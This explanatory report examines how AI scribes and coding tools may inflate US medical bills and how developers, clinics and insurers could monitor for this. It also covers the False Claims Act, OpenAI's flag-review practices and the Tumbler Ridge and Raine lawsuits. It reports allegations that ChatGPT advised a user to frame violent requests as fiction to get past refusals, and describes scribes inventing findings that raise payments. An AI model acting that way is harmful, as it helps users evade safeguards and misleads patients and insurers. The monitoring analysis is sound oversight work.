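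Based on this work, BCBSA announced that roughly $2.3 billion of spending nationwide "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. Outpatient care accounted for $1.67 billion or more of this, and hospital stays for about $663 million. According to BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the researchers searched nationwide for hospitals with the same billing patterns as known AI users. This method is partly circular, because a hospital's rising bills can be the reason it counts as a likely AI user. As Digital Health Insights points out, the research doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, or whether they used any.

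In September, BCBSA put its own cost from AI billing tools at about $942 million over two years, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). This total and the earlier one may not cover the same spending, so the lower one doesn't necessarily correct the higher one.

#### How much a scribe brings in

Studies of individual clinicians avoid some of these problems, but their results vary widely. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that doctors with a scribe saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%. TechTarget puts the extra income at $3,044 a year per doctor, about $254 a month. A study at five sites found only $167 a month, according to HIT Consultant. By contrast, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes an October report by the Peterson Health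 Technology Institute, a non-profit evaluator of medical technology, in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider. Wennberg and colleagues quote a seller of scribes that promises $13,000 a year, almost $1,100 a month.

Some of this money pays for additional visits, which are no cause for suspicion. The UCSF study's lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said it was unclear whether the doctors had provided more services or changed how they coded them. The doctors had also volunteered to use the scribes, and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims, which is mildly reassuring, but insurers often accept a claim if the note supports it, even when the note is wrong.

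Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) give further examples in *Policy brief*, an article in *npj Digital Medicine*. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that affect certain insurance payments, according to the company that sold it the scribe. At a Texas cancer practice, recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky consider the evidence preliminary and stress that a rise may simply reflect details that doctors used to omit.

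GAO was also cautious in a July 2026 briefing, which found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and called their overall effect on health spending uncertain. GAO noted that some products don't store recordings or transcripts, so hospitals themselves may be unable to check the notes. The briefing was written as technical background, and GAO did not audit any hospital's bills for it.

Together, the studies make it likely that AI has contributed to higher bills, but they don't establish how much. Higher coding also does not prove fraud.

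### Were the earlier bills too low?

Doctors, hospitals and software companies reply that the new bills are more accurate than the old ones. A doctor may leave out a long-standing illness or understate how hard a decision was because they are tired, or may choose a low code to avoid being accused of fraud. If a scribe records what the doctor did, the bill rises to the correct level.

Old bills are a poor standard for judging new ones, because coders were making expensive mistakes in both directions long before generative AI. Nassar and colleagues cite an analysis that found Florida clinics billed nearly 9% of primary care visits at too low a level, at a cost of about $114 million a year. They also cite federal inspectors who estimated that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, wrongly paid $6.7 billion for visits in 2010 because of incorrect codes or missing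 documentation.

Trilliant goes further and considers provider fraud an unlikely explanation for its results, because unrelated hospitals or their suppliers would have had to conspire. But if several hospitals bought the same software with the same default instructions, their bills could all rise without any agreement between them. That might not be fraud, but the bills could still be inaccurate. Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, seems to allow for this. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, she says the tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how they are tuned.

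The American Hospital Association also says that patients really are sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. This could explain a gradual rise across the country, but it does not explain well why a few hospitals tripled their anaemia diagnoses in maternity wards in three years while others hardly changed.

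Accurate bills can also cost more without improving anyone's care. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) made this point before most of the billing data existed. If a clinic provides the same treatment but documents it better, patients and employers pay more. The remedy would be to change the rates or the rules, since nobody has done anything wrong.

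#### Everyone who measures has something to gain

BCBSA's members pay less if they can persuade regulators and employers that hospitals exaggerate their claims. Some insurers already lower the level of expensive claims automatically. Cigna began doing so in October 2025 for many visits billed at the two highest levels, unless the documentation clearly supported the level billed. The AHA complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the records.

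Insurers can also profit from fuller records. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member and more for sicker members, so an extra diagnosis can raise the insurer's income. AHA, which represents hospitals and so has an interest in drawing attention to insurers' billing rather than hospitals', cites a finding by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

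The software companies advertise higher revenue to hospitals and accuracy to everyone else. Wennberg and colleagues report that one seller of coding software promises a fivefold return from the first day. Ambience, which sells scribe software, said in a 2025 funding announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Even the Peterson institute's 2025 taskforce included executives from Abridge, Microsoft and other suppliers, although the institute took sole responsibility for the report.

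Insurers and providers may agree more in private than in public. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Axios in 2026 that insurers and providers in its working group accepted that coding intensity had risen. They disagreed about whether that was a problem.

### Invented records

Some people use AI to fabricate medical records, which is very different from writing an overly generous clinic note. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes two US enforcement actions. In a national crackdown in 2025, prosecutors brought cases over $1.17 billion in false claims for telemedicine and genetic tests. Foreign criminals had used AI to produce fake recordings of Medicare patients giving consent. In August 2025, the Justice Department announced its first action over healthcare fraud involving AI, against Troy Health. The company had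 used its own AI platform to enrol more than 300 Medicare patients in one day without their knowledge.

Neither case involved an AI scribe that wrote false notes about real visits. Amador Medina and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in a standard Medicare claim form with invented data. This shows that a chatbot can do the paperwork, but not that criminals are using one on a large scale.

A developer has a better chance of recognising this kind of fraud. Someone who asks for 200 different patient histories with the same expensive diagnosis, or for a recording in which an elderly woman agrees to a genetic test, leaves suspicious requests in the logs. The developer wouldn't need to know what happened during a visit, because none took place. But the criminal may have an innocent explanation, such as needing test data for new software, and the developer would have to look at the account's other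 activity to judge it.

### A million notes and one classifier

Suppose a developer examines a million clinic notes, 1% of which overstate the visit enough to raise the bill. Its classifier catches 90% of the overstated notes and wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. These figures are invented, and a real classifier would probably do worse.

| | Overstated notes | Accurate notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
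| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged notes, or about 15%, are truly overstated. The rest are false alarms, which outnumber the correct flags because accurate notes are so much more common. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flag, the work would take 9,750 hours, or nearly five years for one full-time employee. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

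#### Comparing doctors over time

A developer could count the flags for each doctor rather than treat each flag as an accusation, if the software firm told it which doctor wrote which note. Suppose 1,000 doctors wrote 1,000 notes each, and 20 of them overstated half of theirs, which accounts for all 10,000 overstated notes. The classifier would flag about 475 notes from each of these 20 doctors and about 50 from each of the others. An honest doctor would rarely get more than 70 flags by chance, so the 20 would be easy to find.

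Real doctors differ more than this. A cancer specialist's accurate notes might trigger many more false alarms than a dermatologist's, so the developer would have to compare doctors with similar patients.

The method fails if the software exaggerates a few of every doctor's notes. Each doctor would then have ten overstated notes and about 58 flags, and nobody would stand out. Comparing the flags with those from the months before the clinics adopted the scribe might reveal the change, because the total would rise from 50,000 to 58,500. But the total would also rise to 58,500 if every note was accurate and the scribe's longer notes raised the classifier's false alarm rate from 5% to 5.85%.

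#### Linking notes to claims

The best way to sort the flags is to add information from outside the note. Suppose a note says the doctor reviewed a new X-ray. Somebody normally bills for taking an X-ray, so it is suspicious if no such claim exists. If a check of this kind raised a warning for 80% of the 9,000 overstated notes and 2% of the 49,500 accurate ones, 8,190 notes would remain, and 7,200 of them (88%) would be overstated.

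These error rates are also invented, and they are optimistic. The check resembles what Wennberg and colleagues did with anaemia and transfusions. It works only where the care should have led to a separate claim, which asking about the stairs would not. Insurers have the opposite problem from developers. Amador Medina and colleagues point out that insurers hold the claims but rarely have the clinical information to validate them.

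### Who holds the evidence?

The table shows where the records of a visit usually end up.

| Record | Who holds it | When the developer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The scribe company or the clinic, if either keeps it | While its own service turns the audio into text |
| Prompt, with transcript and instructions | The scribe company, and sometimes the host or developer | If it runs the model itself, and afterwards only if its contract allows storage |
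| Draft note | The scribe company, and sometimes the host or developer | On the same terms as the prompt |
| Signed note | The clinic | If someone later puts it into a prompt |
| Claim | The clinic, its billing company and the insurer | If a coding tool that uses its model prepares the codes |
| Audit result | The auditor, the insurer and usually the clinic | If one of them reports it |

Coding tools could change this arrangement. If a hospital used the same developer's model to draft notes and choose billing codes, the developer might process the transcript, the signed note and the codes within a few hours. It would still have to recognise that all three records belonged to the same visit, which is difficult if two software firms send them through separate accounts.

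Outsiders also have difficulty finding out whose model a product uses. The clearest public link is OpenAI's statement that Abridge and Ambience build on its API, though OpenAI doesn't specify which of their features depend on its models. Wennberg and colleagues list announcements about Microsoft's DAX Copilot and about a trial of Augmedix at HCA Healthcare that was part of an agreement with Google Cloud, but they don't name the underlying model in either case. Nassar and colleagues describe the design of Oracle's coding system in detail, but mostly refer to its central part as a large language model.

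As a result, nobody can use the published billing studies to tell whether one company's model exaggerates more than another's. Trilliant doesn't name its six hospital systems, and BCBSA doesn't know which tools its hospitals had.

### What a hospital can learn from its doctors

Unlike the developer and the insurer, the hospital that uses a scribe has access to the doctor, who was in the room and can recognise an invented symptom at once. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what doctors at a large US hospital system reported about the notes Abridge drafted for them.

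The study covered 50,123 visits and 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors could comment on a note inside the app. The team grouped the comments by meaning, much as Clio does with conversations, and removed those unrelated to patient safety. That left 390 comments, of which 72 were about medication, such as a wrong dose, and 37 were about mistakes over who had said something or who was present, like the husband's remark about his knee. Doctors also reported notes that listed conditions the patient didn't have.

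In a separate survey of doctors who used various scribes, some said the scribes had invented or distorted examination findings, diagnoses and billing details. A hospital can therefore detect the kind of error that raises a bill. The survey doesn't show how often such errors occur, or whether they raise bills more often than they lower them.

Its main weakness as a monitoring system is that doctors rarely comment. They commented on fewer than 1% of visits, and 415 of the 470 doctors never did. One doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and a single sleep specialist seems to have produced a whole category of complaints. Dai, Huang and colleagues warn that a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. Doctors who sign notes without reading them won't report anything either, and those who like the higher payment have little reason to.

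A hospital could find errors that nobody reports by comparing each of the AI scribe's drafts with the signed note. If doctors often deleted "worsening", the hospital would know the scribe was adding it too often. If they stopped deleting it after a few months, the scribe might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped checking. Somebody would have to listen to a few recordings to find out which.

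Google staff would also leave much of this work to hospitals. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose that a medical product's developers watch for changes in its performance, while the organisations that adopt it check whether it is safe in daily use. They acknowledge that data held in separate places may limit this monitoring. They evaluate AI on accuracy, safety and usefulness. An overstated note would count as inaccurate, but their framework has no separate category for what a patient or insurer pays.

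### A monitoring design that could work

Companies could do most of the work by checking only the records they already hold. If their separate checks flagged the same clinic, an auditor could combine the records of a few visits.

1. The software firm checks each draft against the transcript and keeps monthly totals, for each clinic, of unsupported statements that could affect payment.
2. The clinic saves each draft with the signed note, and keeps a small random sample of recordings if the patients agree. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the clinic's revenue compares them.
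3. An insurer or regulator compares the bills of clinics with and without scribes, and looks for diagnoses that the expected treatment didn't follow.
4. If unsupported statements and bills rise at the same clinic, an independent auditor examines the recording, prompt, note and claim for a sample of visits.
5. The auditor tells the software firm and the developer what kind of error it found, without passing on patients' details.

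Before any clinic uses the model, the developer can give it the same transcript twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to justify the highest possible payment, and have medical coders compare the notes. If the second set of instructions leads the model to invent a worsening illness, the developer can train it not to. Where its contracts let it scan prompts, the developer can also search for such instructions, which are much easier to recognise than an overstated note because a single template may affect thousands of visits.

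The audio checks can be small. If 1% of a clinic's notes were overstated, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the clinic overstated half its notes, a reviewer who compared ten randomly chosen recordings with the signed notes would almost certainly find out. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend such audits. They also want hospitals to prevent doctors from accepting drafts automatically.

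The design depends on clinics and software firms that may profit from the higher bills, so an insurer or regulator would probably have to require it. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could leave the developer out. Comparing with clinics that don't use scribes will become harder as more clinics adopt them. By then insurers may also have lowered their rates for everyone, which would hide part of the change and penalise the clinics that had billed correctly.

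A clinic can also overcharge by billing a higher code than an accurate note supports. Checking the scribe won't catch this, but an ordinary audit that compares the note with the claim can.

Dishonest doctors who know how the system works would be the hardest to catch. A doctor could falsely say aloud that a knee is swollen or that the patient's arthritis has progressed. The recording, transcript, note and claim would then all match, and an auditor would need the patient's account or a second examination to discover that they were false.

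## Do developers have reason to look, and to act on what they find?

A developer could compare draft notes with transcripts fairly cheaply, without storing either. Whether it does depends on what it stands to gain or lose by finding something. Court cases over shootings and suicides now provide some evidence of these incentives. For medical billing, they must mostly be inferred, because no developer appears to have announced such a search.

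### What a company gains or loses by looking

*Deployment Corrections* lists reasons a company might hesitate to restrict a model after finding a problem. The company could lose income, face legal claims, damage its reputation or fall behind less careful competitors.

But a company that doesn't look for harms can also end up in court. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most were about ChatGPT. Another 30 followed on September 2, 2026, all concerning one school shooting.

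| Reason | Favours looking? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring takes computing and staff | No | Evidence, though costs vary widely. OpenAI's closest monitoring is expensive, but a Clio run is cheap. |
| Customers may leave | No | Some evidence, from the 2026 dispute over data retention. |
| Courts can demand the records | No | Evidence. In December 2026 a judge refused to keep one ChatGPT user's conversations secret. |
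| Fuller notes help to sell scribes, and so the models behind them | No | Inference. Scribe companies advertise higher revenue, but nobody has shown that this influences a developer. |
| Victims sue | Yes | Evidence, for violence and self-harm. |
| Governments sue or regulate | Yes | Evidence. Florida and California both sued OpenAI in 2026. |
| Users lose trust | Yes | Mostly inference. ChatGPT gained users while the lawsuits accumulated. |

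Lawsuits are probably the strongest pressure on developers to look for harms, but they depend on victims who know they were harmed. A family knows that it has lost a child, but few patients would notice an extra $50 on a bill or hire a lawyer over it.

The False Claims Act is the most likely source of pressure over billing in the United States. It lets the government recover money it paid on false claims, and it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf.

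### How the False Claims Act works

The Act covers claims for federal money, such as a bill to Medicare. State laws cover most fraud against private insurers. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a company is liable if it knowingly presents a false claim or causes someone else to present one. It is also liable if it knowingly causes someone to make a false record that could influence a payment. A company can therefore be liable for a bill that someone else sends. In the arthritic knee case, the word "worsening" could be such a record if it was false, because it moved the visit to a higher code.

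"Knowingly" has three meanings in the Act, and none requires intent to defraud. The U.S. Supreme Court defined each in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). The examples in the table are invented.

| State of mind | What it means | What it might look like at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company is aware that the claim is false | Staff read a customer's instructions to record every chronic condition as worsening, and learn that clinics bill Medicare on the resulting notes |
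| Deliberate ignorance | The company is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false, and intentionally avoids checking | A nurse complains about invented symptoms, and a manager cancels the check for fear of what it would find |
| Reckless disregard | The company is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and goes ahead anyway | Staff see unsupported diagnoses in most of a clinic's notes, and change nothing |

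In each example, a court would also have to decide whether the developer caused the false claim, which is harder to prove when a software firm, a doctor and a clinic all come between the model and the bill.

A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 for each violation, adjusted for inflation. If a clinic overcharged Medicare by $50 on each of 1,000 visits, three times the loss would be $150,000. If a court counted each bill as a separate violation, the penalties would add at least $5 million. Such a case falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but penalties under the Act can ruin a small company.

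The Act also rewards early disclosure. A company that tells the government everything it knows within 30 days of first learning it, and then cooperates fully, may owe as little as twice the loss. The lower amount is not available if a case has already begun or if the company already knows of an investigation.

An employee who sues on the government's behalf can keep part of the money recovered, so a developer that dismisses an alert has less reason to expect it to stay secret. In *Blame It on the Bot*, the lawyers Robbins and Pietragallo (2025) expect data scientists to become a new source of these suits, because data scientists know how a company trained its system and what behavior it rewarded. The lawyers also note that the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider how a company manages the risk of misconduct involving AI. A developer that had looked for inflated notes and acted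 on what it found could show prosecutors that work.

Enforcement is limited, however. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) puts federal recoveries at more than $5 billion a year. Improper payments in federal health insurance exceeded $100 billion in 2023, although many were mistakes. The paper also cites an analysis of Medicare audits in which 2.5% of doctors' services showed signs of upcoding. A company might reasonably conclude from these numbers that it was unlikely to face enforcement.

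### Two software companies that paid

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large seller of electronic health records software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million after the government accused the company of cheating to get its software certified. The government offered clinics incentive payments for using certified software. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the certification test required 16 drug codes, and the company typed those 16 into its software when it should have built a way to retrieve any code from a complete database. Clinics then claimed incentive payments for software that didn't qualify, and the government said eClinicalWorks had caused those false claims.

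A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the case and received about $30 million. The company also had to pay for independent oversight of its software for five years. It settled without any court finding that it was liable.

Practice Fusion, another records company, agreed to pay $145 million in 2020. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, which it had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would appear on doctors' screens. The opioid maker's marketing department helped design the alert, which both companies expected to increase prescriptions. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the case as the first criminal action against a seller of health records software. The settlement also covered unproven civil allegations that Practice Fusion had taken money for 13 other sets of alerts and, like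 eClinicalWorks, had misled its certifier.

These cases show that the government will pursue a software company over claims its customers submitted, but they are weaker precedents for pursuing the developer of a general model. Both companies sold products made for clinics, and the government accused both of deceiving the body that certified those products. A developer selling access to a general model has usually made no official promise about medical records, and nobody pays it to influence doctors' decisions. OpenAI's 2024 health contract left billing and coding to the customer, although a private contract can't bind the government.

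A developer would come closer to these precedents if it sold its own coding tool, advertised the extra revenue, or helped a customer write instructions that exaggerated visits.

There appears to be no public False Claims Act case against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google over notes or bills written with their models. One could exist, since whistleblowers file these suits under seal. So far the Justice Department has focused on companies closer to patient care. Robbins and Pietragallo report that the department has sent subpoenas to drug makers and digital health companies about AI tools that prompt doctors to recommend particular treatments.

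### Does ignorance protect a developer?

If liability depends on knowledge, a company's lawyers might advise it not to look. The SuperValu decision partly supports that advice. The whistleblowers in that case accused two pharmacy chains of giving many customers discounts while reporting their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices. Lower courts ruled for the chains, reasoning that someone could honestly have read the phrase that way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the test is what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim.

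A developer that doesn't suspect a problem therefore probably has a defence, even if a more curious company would have found it. If it tests its customers' notes, finds them inflated and carries on, it is worse off than if it had never tested. But testing is less risky because the Court focuses on what the developer knew at the time of the claim. Discovering the problem in June doesn't make May's bills knowing fraud, though the developer would struggle to plead ignorance about July's.

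The defence fails once the company has reason to suspect something and avoids checking, so its motive for not checking matters a great deal. A developer that deletes clinics' notes because hospitals demanded confidentiality has an innocent explanation. But if a manager wrote that it would be better not to know, prosecutors can use that as evidence that the company avoided checking on purpose.

The Court held that unclear billing rules don't by themselves excuse a company that believed its claims were false. If coders disagree and a clinic honestly thought the higher code was the better one, the clinic lacks the knowledge required for liability.

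A company can also get into legal trouble by checking only for errors that lower its income. Robbins and Pietragallo describe government cases against Medicare Advantage insurers that used algorithms to find diagnoses that would raise their income, but not to find and correct false ones. Prosecutors might object on the same grounds to a medical coding tool that searched every note for missed diagnoses but never for unsupported ones. This is an inference from the insurers' cases, and no court appears to have applied that reasoning to a model developer.

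Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court may also combine what different departments knew, so a large company may know more than any of its employees does. Robbins and Pietragallo say only that this could "arguably" establish a company's intent. The doctrine might matter when support staff receive the complaints and other staff hold the classifiers, as happened with Allan Brooks.

The clinic would have the most trouble claiming it didn't know, because its doctor was in the room and signed the note. The law firm Parsons Behle warns doctors that they can't escape responsibility by blaming the AI, and that reckless disregard is enough for liability. Prosecutors would therefore probably start with the clinic, then consider the scribe company, and turn to the developer last, if at all.

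### What OpenAI does after a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, explains how the company responds to users who may be planning violence. The person who reviews a flagged account can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria.

The table combines these rules with the alerts that OpenAI sends to business customers under Private Safety Processing.

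| Who hears from OpenAI | When, and what they learn |
|---|---|
| The user | When reviewers confirm a serious enough violation, the user loses access. OpenAI may ban the person's other accounts too. The user can appeal. |
| The business customer | When automated systems find a pattern across exchanges, the customer gets the full alert. |
| The police | When conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". |
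| A parent | When the system and human reviewers see possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account. The parent may get a notice but can't read the conversation. |
| A trusted contact | When an adult user may need support and has named someone to tell. OpenAI announced this as a coming feature in April. |

OpenAI's description includes no formal warning before a ban, though ChatGPT may refuse a request or suggest a crisis service. The description also has no rule for reporting financial crime. OpenAI has shared information about two foreign influence operations with the authorities, so it can report non-violent wrongdoing if it chooses.

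Companies must report child sexual abuse material, but much of the rest is left to their own judgment. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves with no requirement to report violent threats.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

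OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its systems had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had examined it. The company confirmed to the Associated Press that it had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and decided against it (*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company then contacted the police.

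The decision depended on a threshold that OpenAI has worded in two ways. The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canadian officials, OpenAI said its reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". The difference matters in a case like this one because a credible plan for an attack months away would meet the first test but fail the second.

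#### What the plaintiffs allege

Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes an amended complaint filed on December 8 by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant. He alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral to the police and that the company rejected it twice, partly to protect its reputation and valuation. He also alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction, and that it last messaged her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

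Complaints filed in September blamed Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public relations and policy work, or someone under him, for overruling the investigators. The plaintiffs made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they suspect it but can't yet prove it.

No court has ruled on these allegations.

#### How OpenAI has responded

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. OpenAI also denies that Sam Altman took part in the decision or that the company was protecting its public image.

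OpenAI argued in a motion to dismiss, made public in early December, that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes its claim that it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. It also says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

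Those totals support OpenAI's claim that the model often behaved as intended. They also help the plaintiffs, who can ask why 1,800 refusals didn't lead anyone to look at the second account. The totals don't show how many refusals came from that account or whether OpenAI's investigators saw them.

In earlier motions, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It argued that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia apparently disagrees, since it is suing in California. The court will hear the motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027.

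In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Michigan Public reported. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Two weeks after the shooting, it told Canadian officials in a letter that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, would set up direct contact with the authorities there, and was improving its detection of banned users who return. The April rules no longer require a user to state the target, method and time of an attack. Under them, reviewers might well have referred the June 2025 account, but it is unclear whether the police could have prevented an attack eight months later.

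#### Detection can weaken a defence

OpenAI faces another suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In the Canadian cases, OpenAI can't as easily argue that it knew nothing, because its staff read the conversations and debated what to do, so it relies more heavily on the argument that it had no duty.

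California is suing OpenAI partly for inadequate monitoring, so a cynical company that flagged less or stopped looking would be exposed to that kind of claim. If courts decide that developers have no duty to warn, detecting harms will carry less legal risk. If they decide that a duty begins only when staff read a flag, developers will have a reason to leave flags unread.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had many signals about their son and acted on none of them. According to their complaint, the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The parents say OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

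OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

If the parents' count is right, even a cautious rule that referred the case to a person only at scores of 90% or higher would have applied 23 times. But OpenAI had no team searching for self-harm at the time. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental notices, which address this gap for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

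### Should a developer report a suspected crime?

A developer may be the only one that has seen a warning, and making a report is a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives. But most people who write about violence hurt nobody. Some are novelists, and others are frightened or angry.

Suppose a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. It reports 90% of those to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the rest. The police would receive 900 correct reports and about 10,000 wrong ones, so roughly one report in 12 would be right. These numbers are invented, but with so many users, even a very low error rate would send officers to the homes of thousands of innocent people. Some users might also stop telling a chatbot about thoughts they have told nobody else.

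Treating a dangerous user strictly can drive them to a competitor. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar received a series of cautious answers in autumn 2025, then wrote that she disliked the new version and would switch to another AI. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is a defendant's account of one person, but the risk is obvious, since OpenAI can't see what someone asks a competitor's AI.

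Confidentiality may also end sooner than users expect. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal Van Rootselaar's conversations in full. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she let the company remove practical guidance on weapons and references to other people. The parties were still arguing over the complete logs.

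#### A clinic whose notes look inflated

A developer that suspects inflated billing has more time to rule out innocent explanations than one that suspects a planned shooting, because an insurer can recover the money lost during a month's delay. Leder-Luis and Malani treat upcoding, a form of inflated billing, as mainly a transfer from insurer to provider, because the patient received the right care and only the bill was wrong. The developer therefore also has less justification for exposing patients' records on a suspicion.

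Suppose an automated check finds that 30% of one clinic's drafts describe a chronic condition as worsening with no support in the transcript, compared with 3% at other clinics with similar patients. The developer should first ask the software firm for an explanation, without accusing anyone. Perhaps the clinic's doctors examine patients after the recording stops and type in their findings, in which case the notes may be accurate.

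If the firm's instructions instead tell the model to write "worsening", the developer can demand that the firm remove them, and suspend the firm's account if it refuses. The demand gives a dishonest firm a chance to hide the evidence, so the developer should first save the instructions and its own totals, as far as its contract allows.

Once staff have read such instructions, the developer can't easily claim ignorance if it keeps serving the firm as before. It could report the matter to a government health inspector. US privacy rules let a supplier disclose patient information to such an agency if it believes in good faith that a clinic is breaking the law. The developer could start by sharing the instructions and the totals, and leave the inspector to obtain the patients' notes and claims. It shouldn't call the case fraud without knowing what the clinic billed or believed.

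OpenAI's published rules on violence neither require such a report nor explain how staff would make one. Under the False Claims Act, a developer that feared it shared the liability would have reason to hurry, because it would have to report the problem within 30 days of first learning of it to qualify for lower damages. The software firm might take that long to answer the developer's first question.
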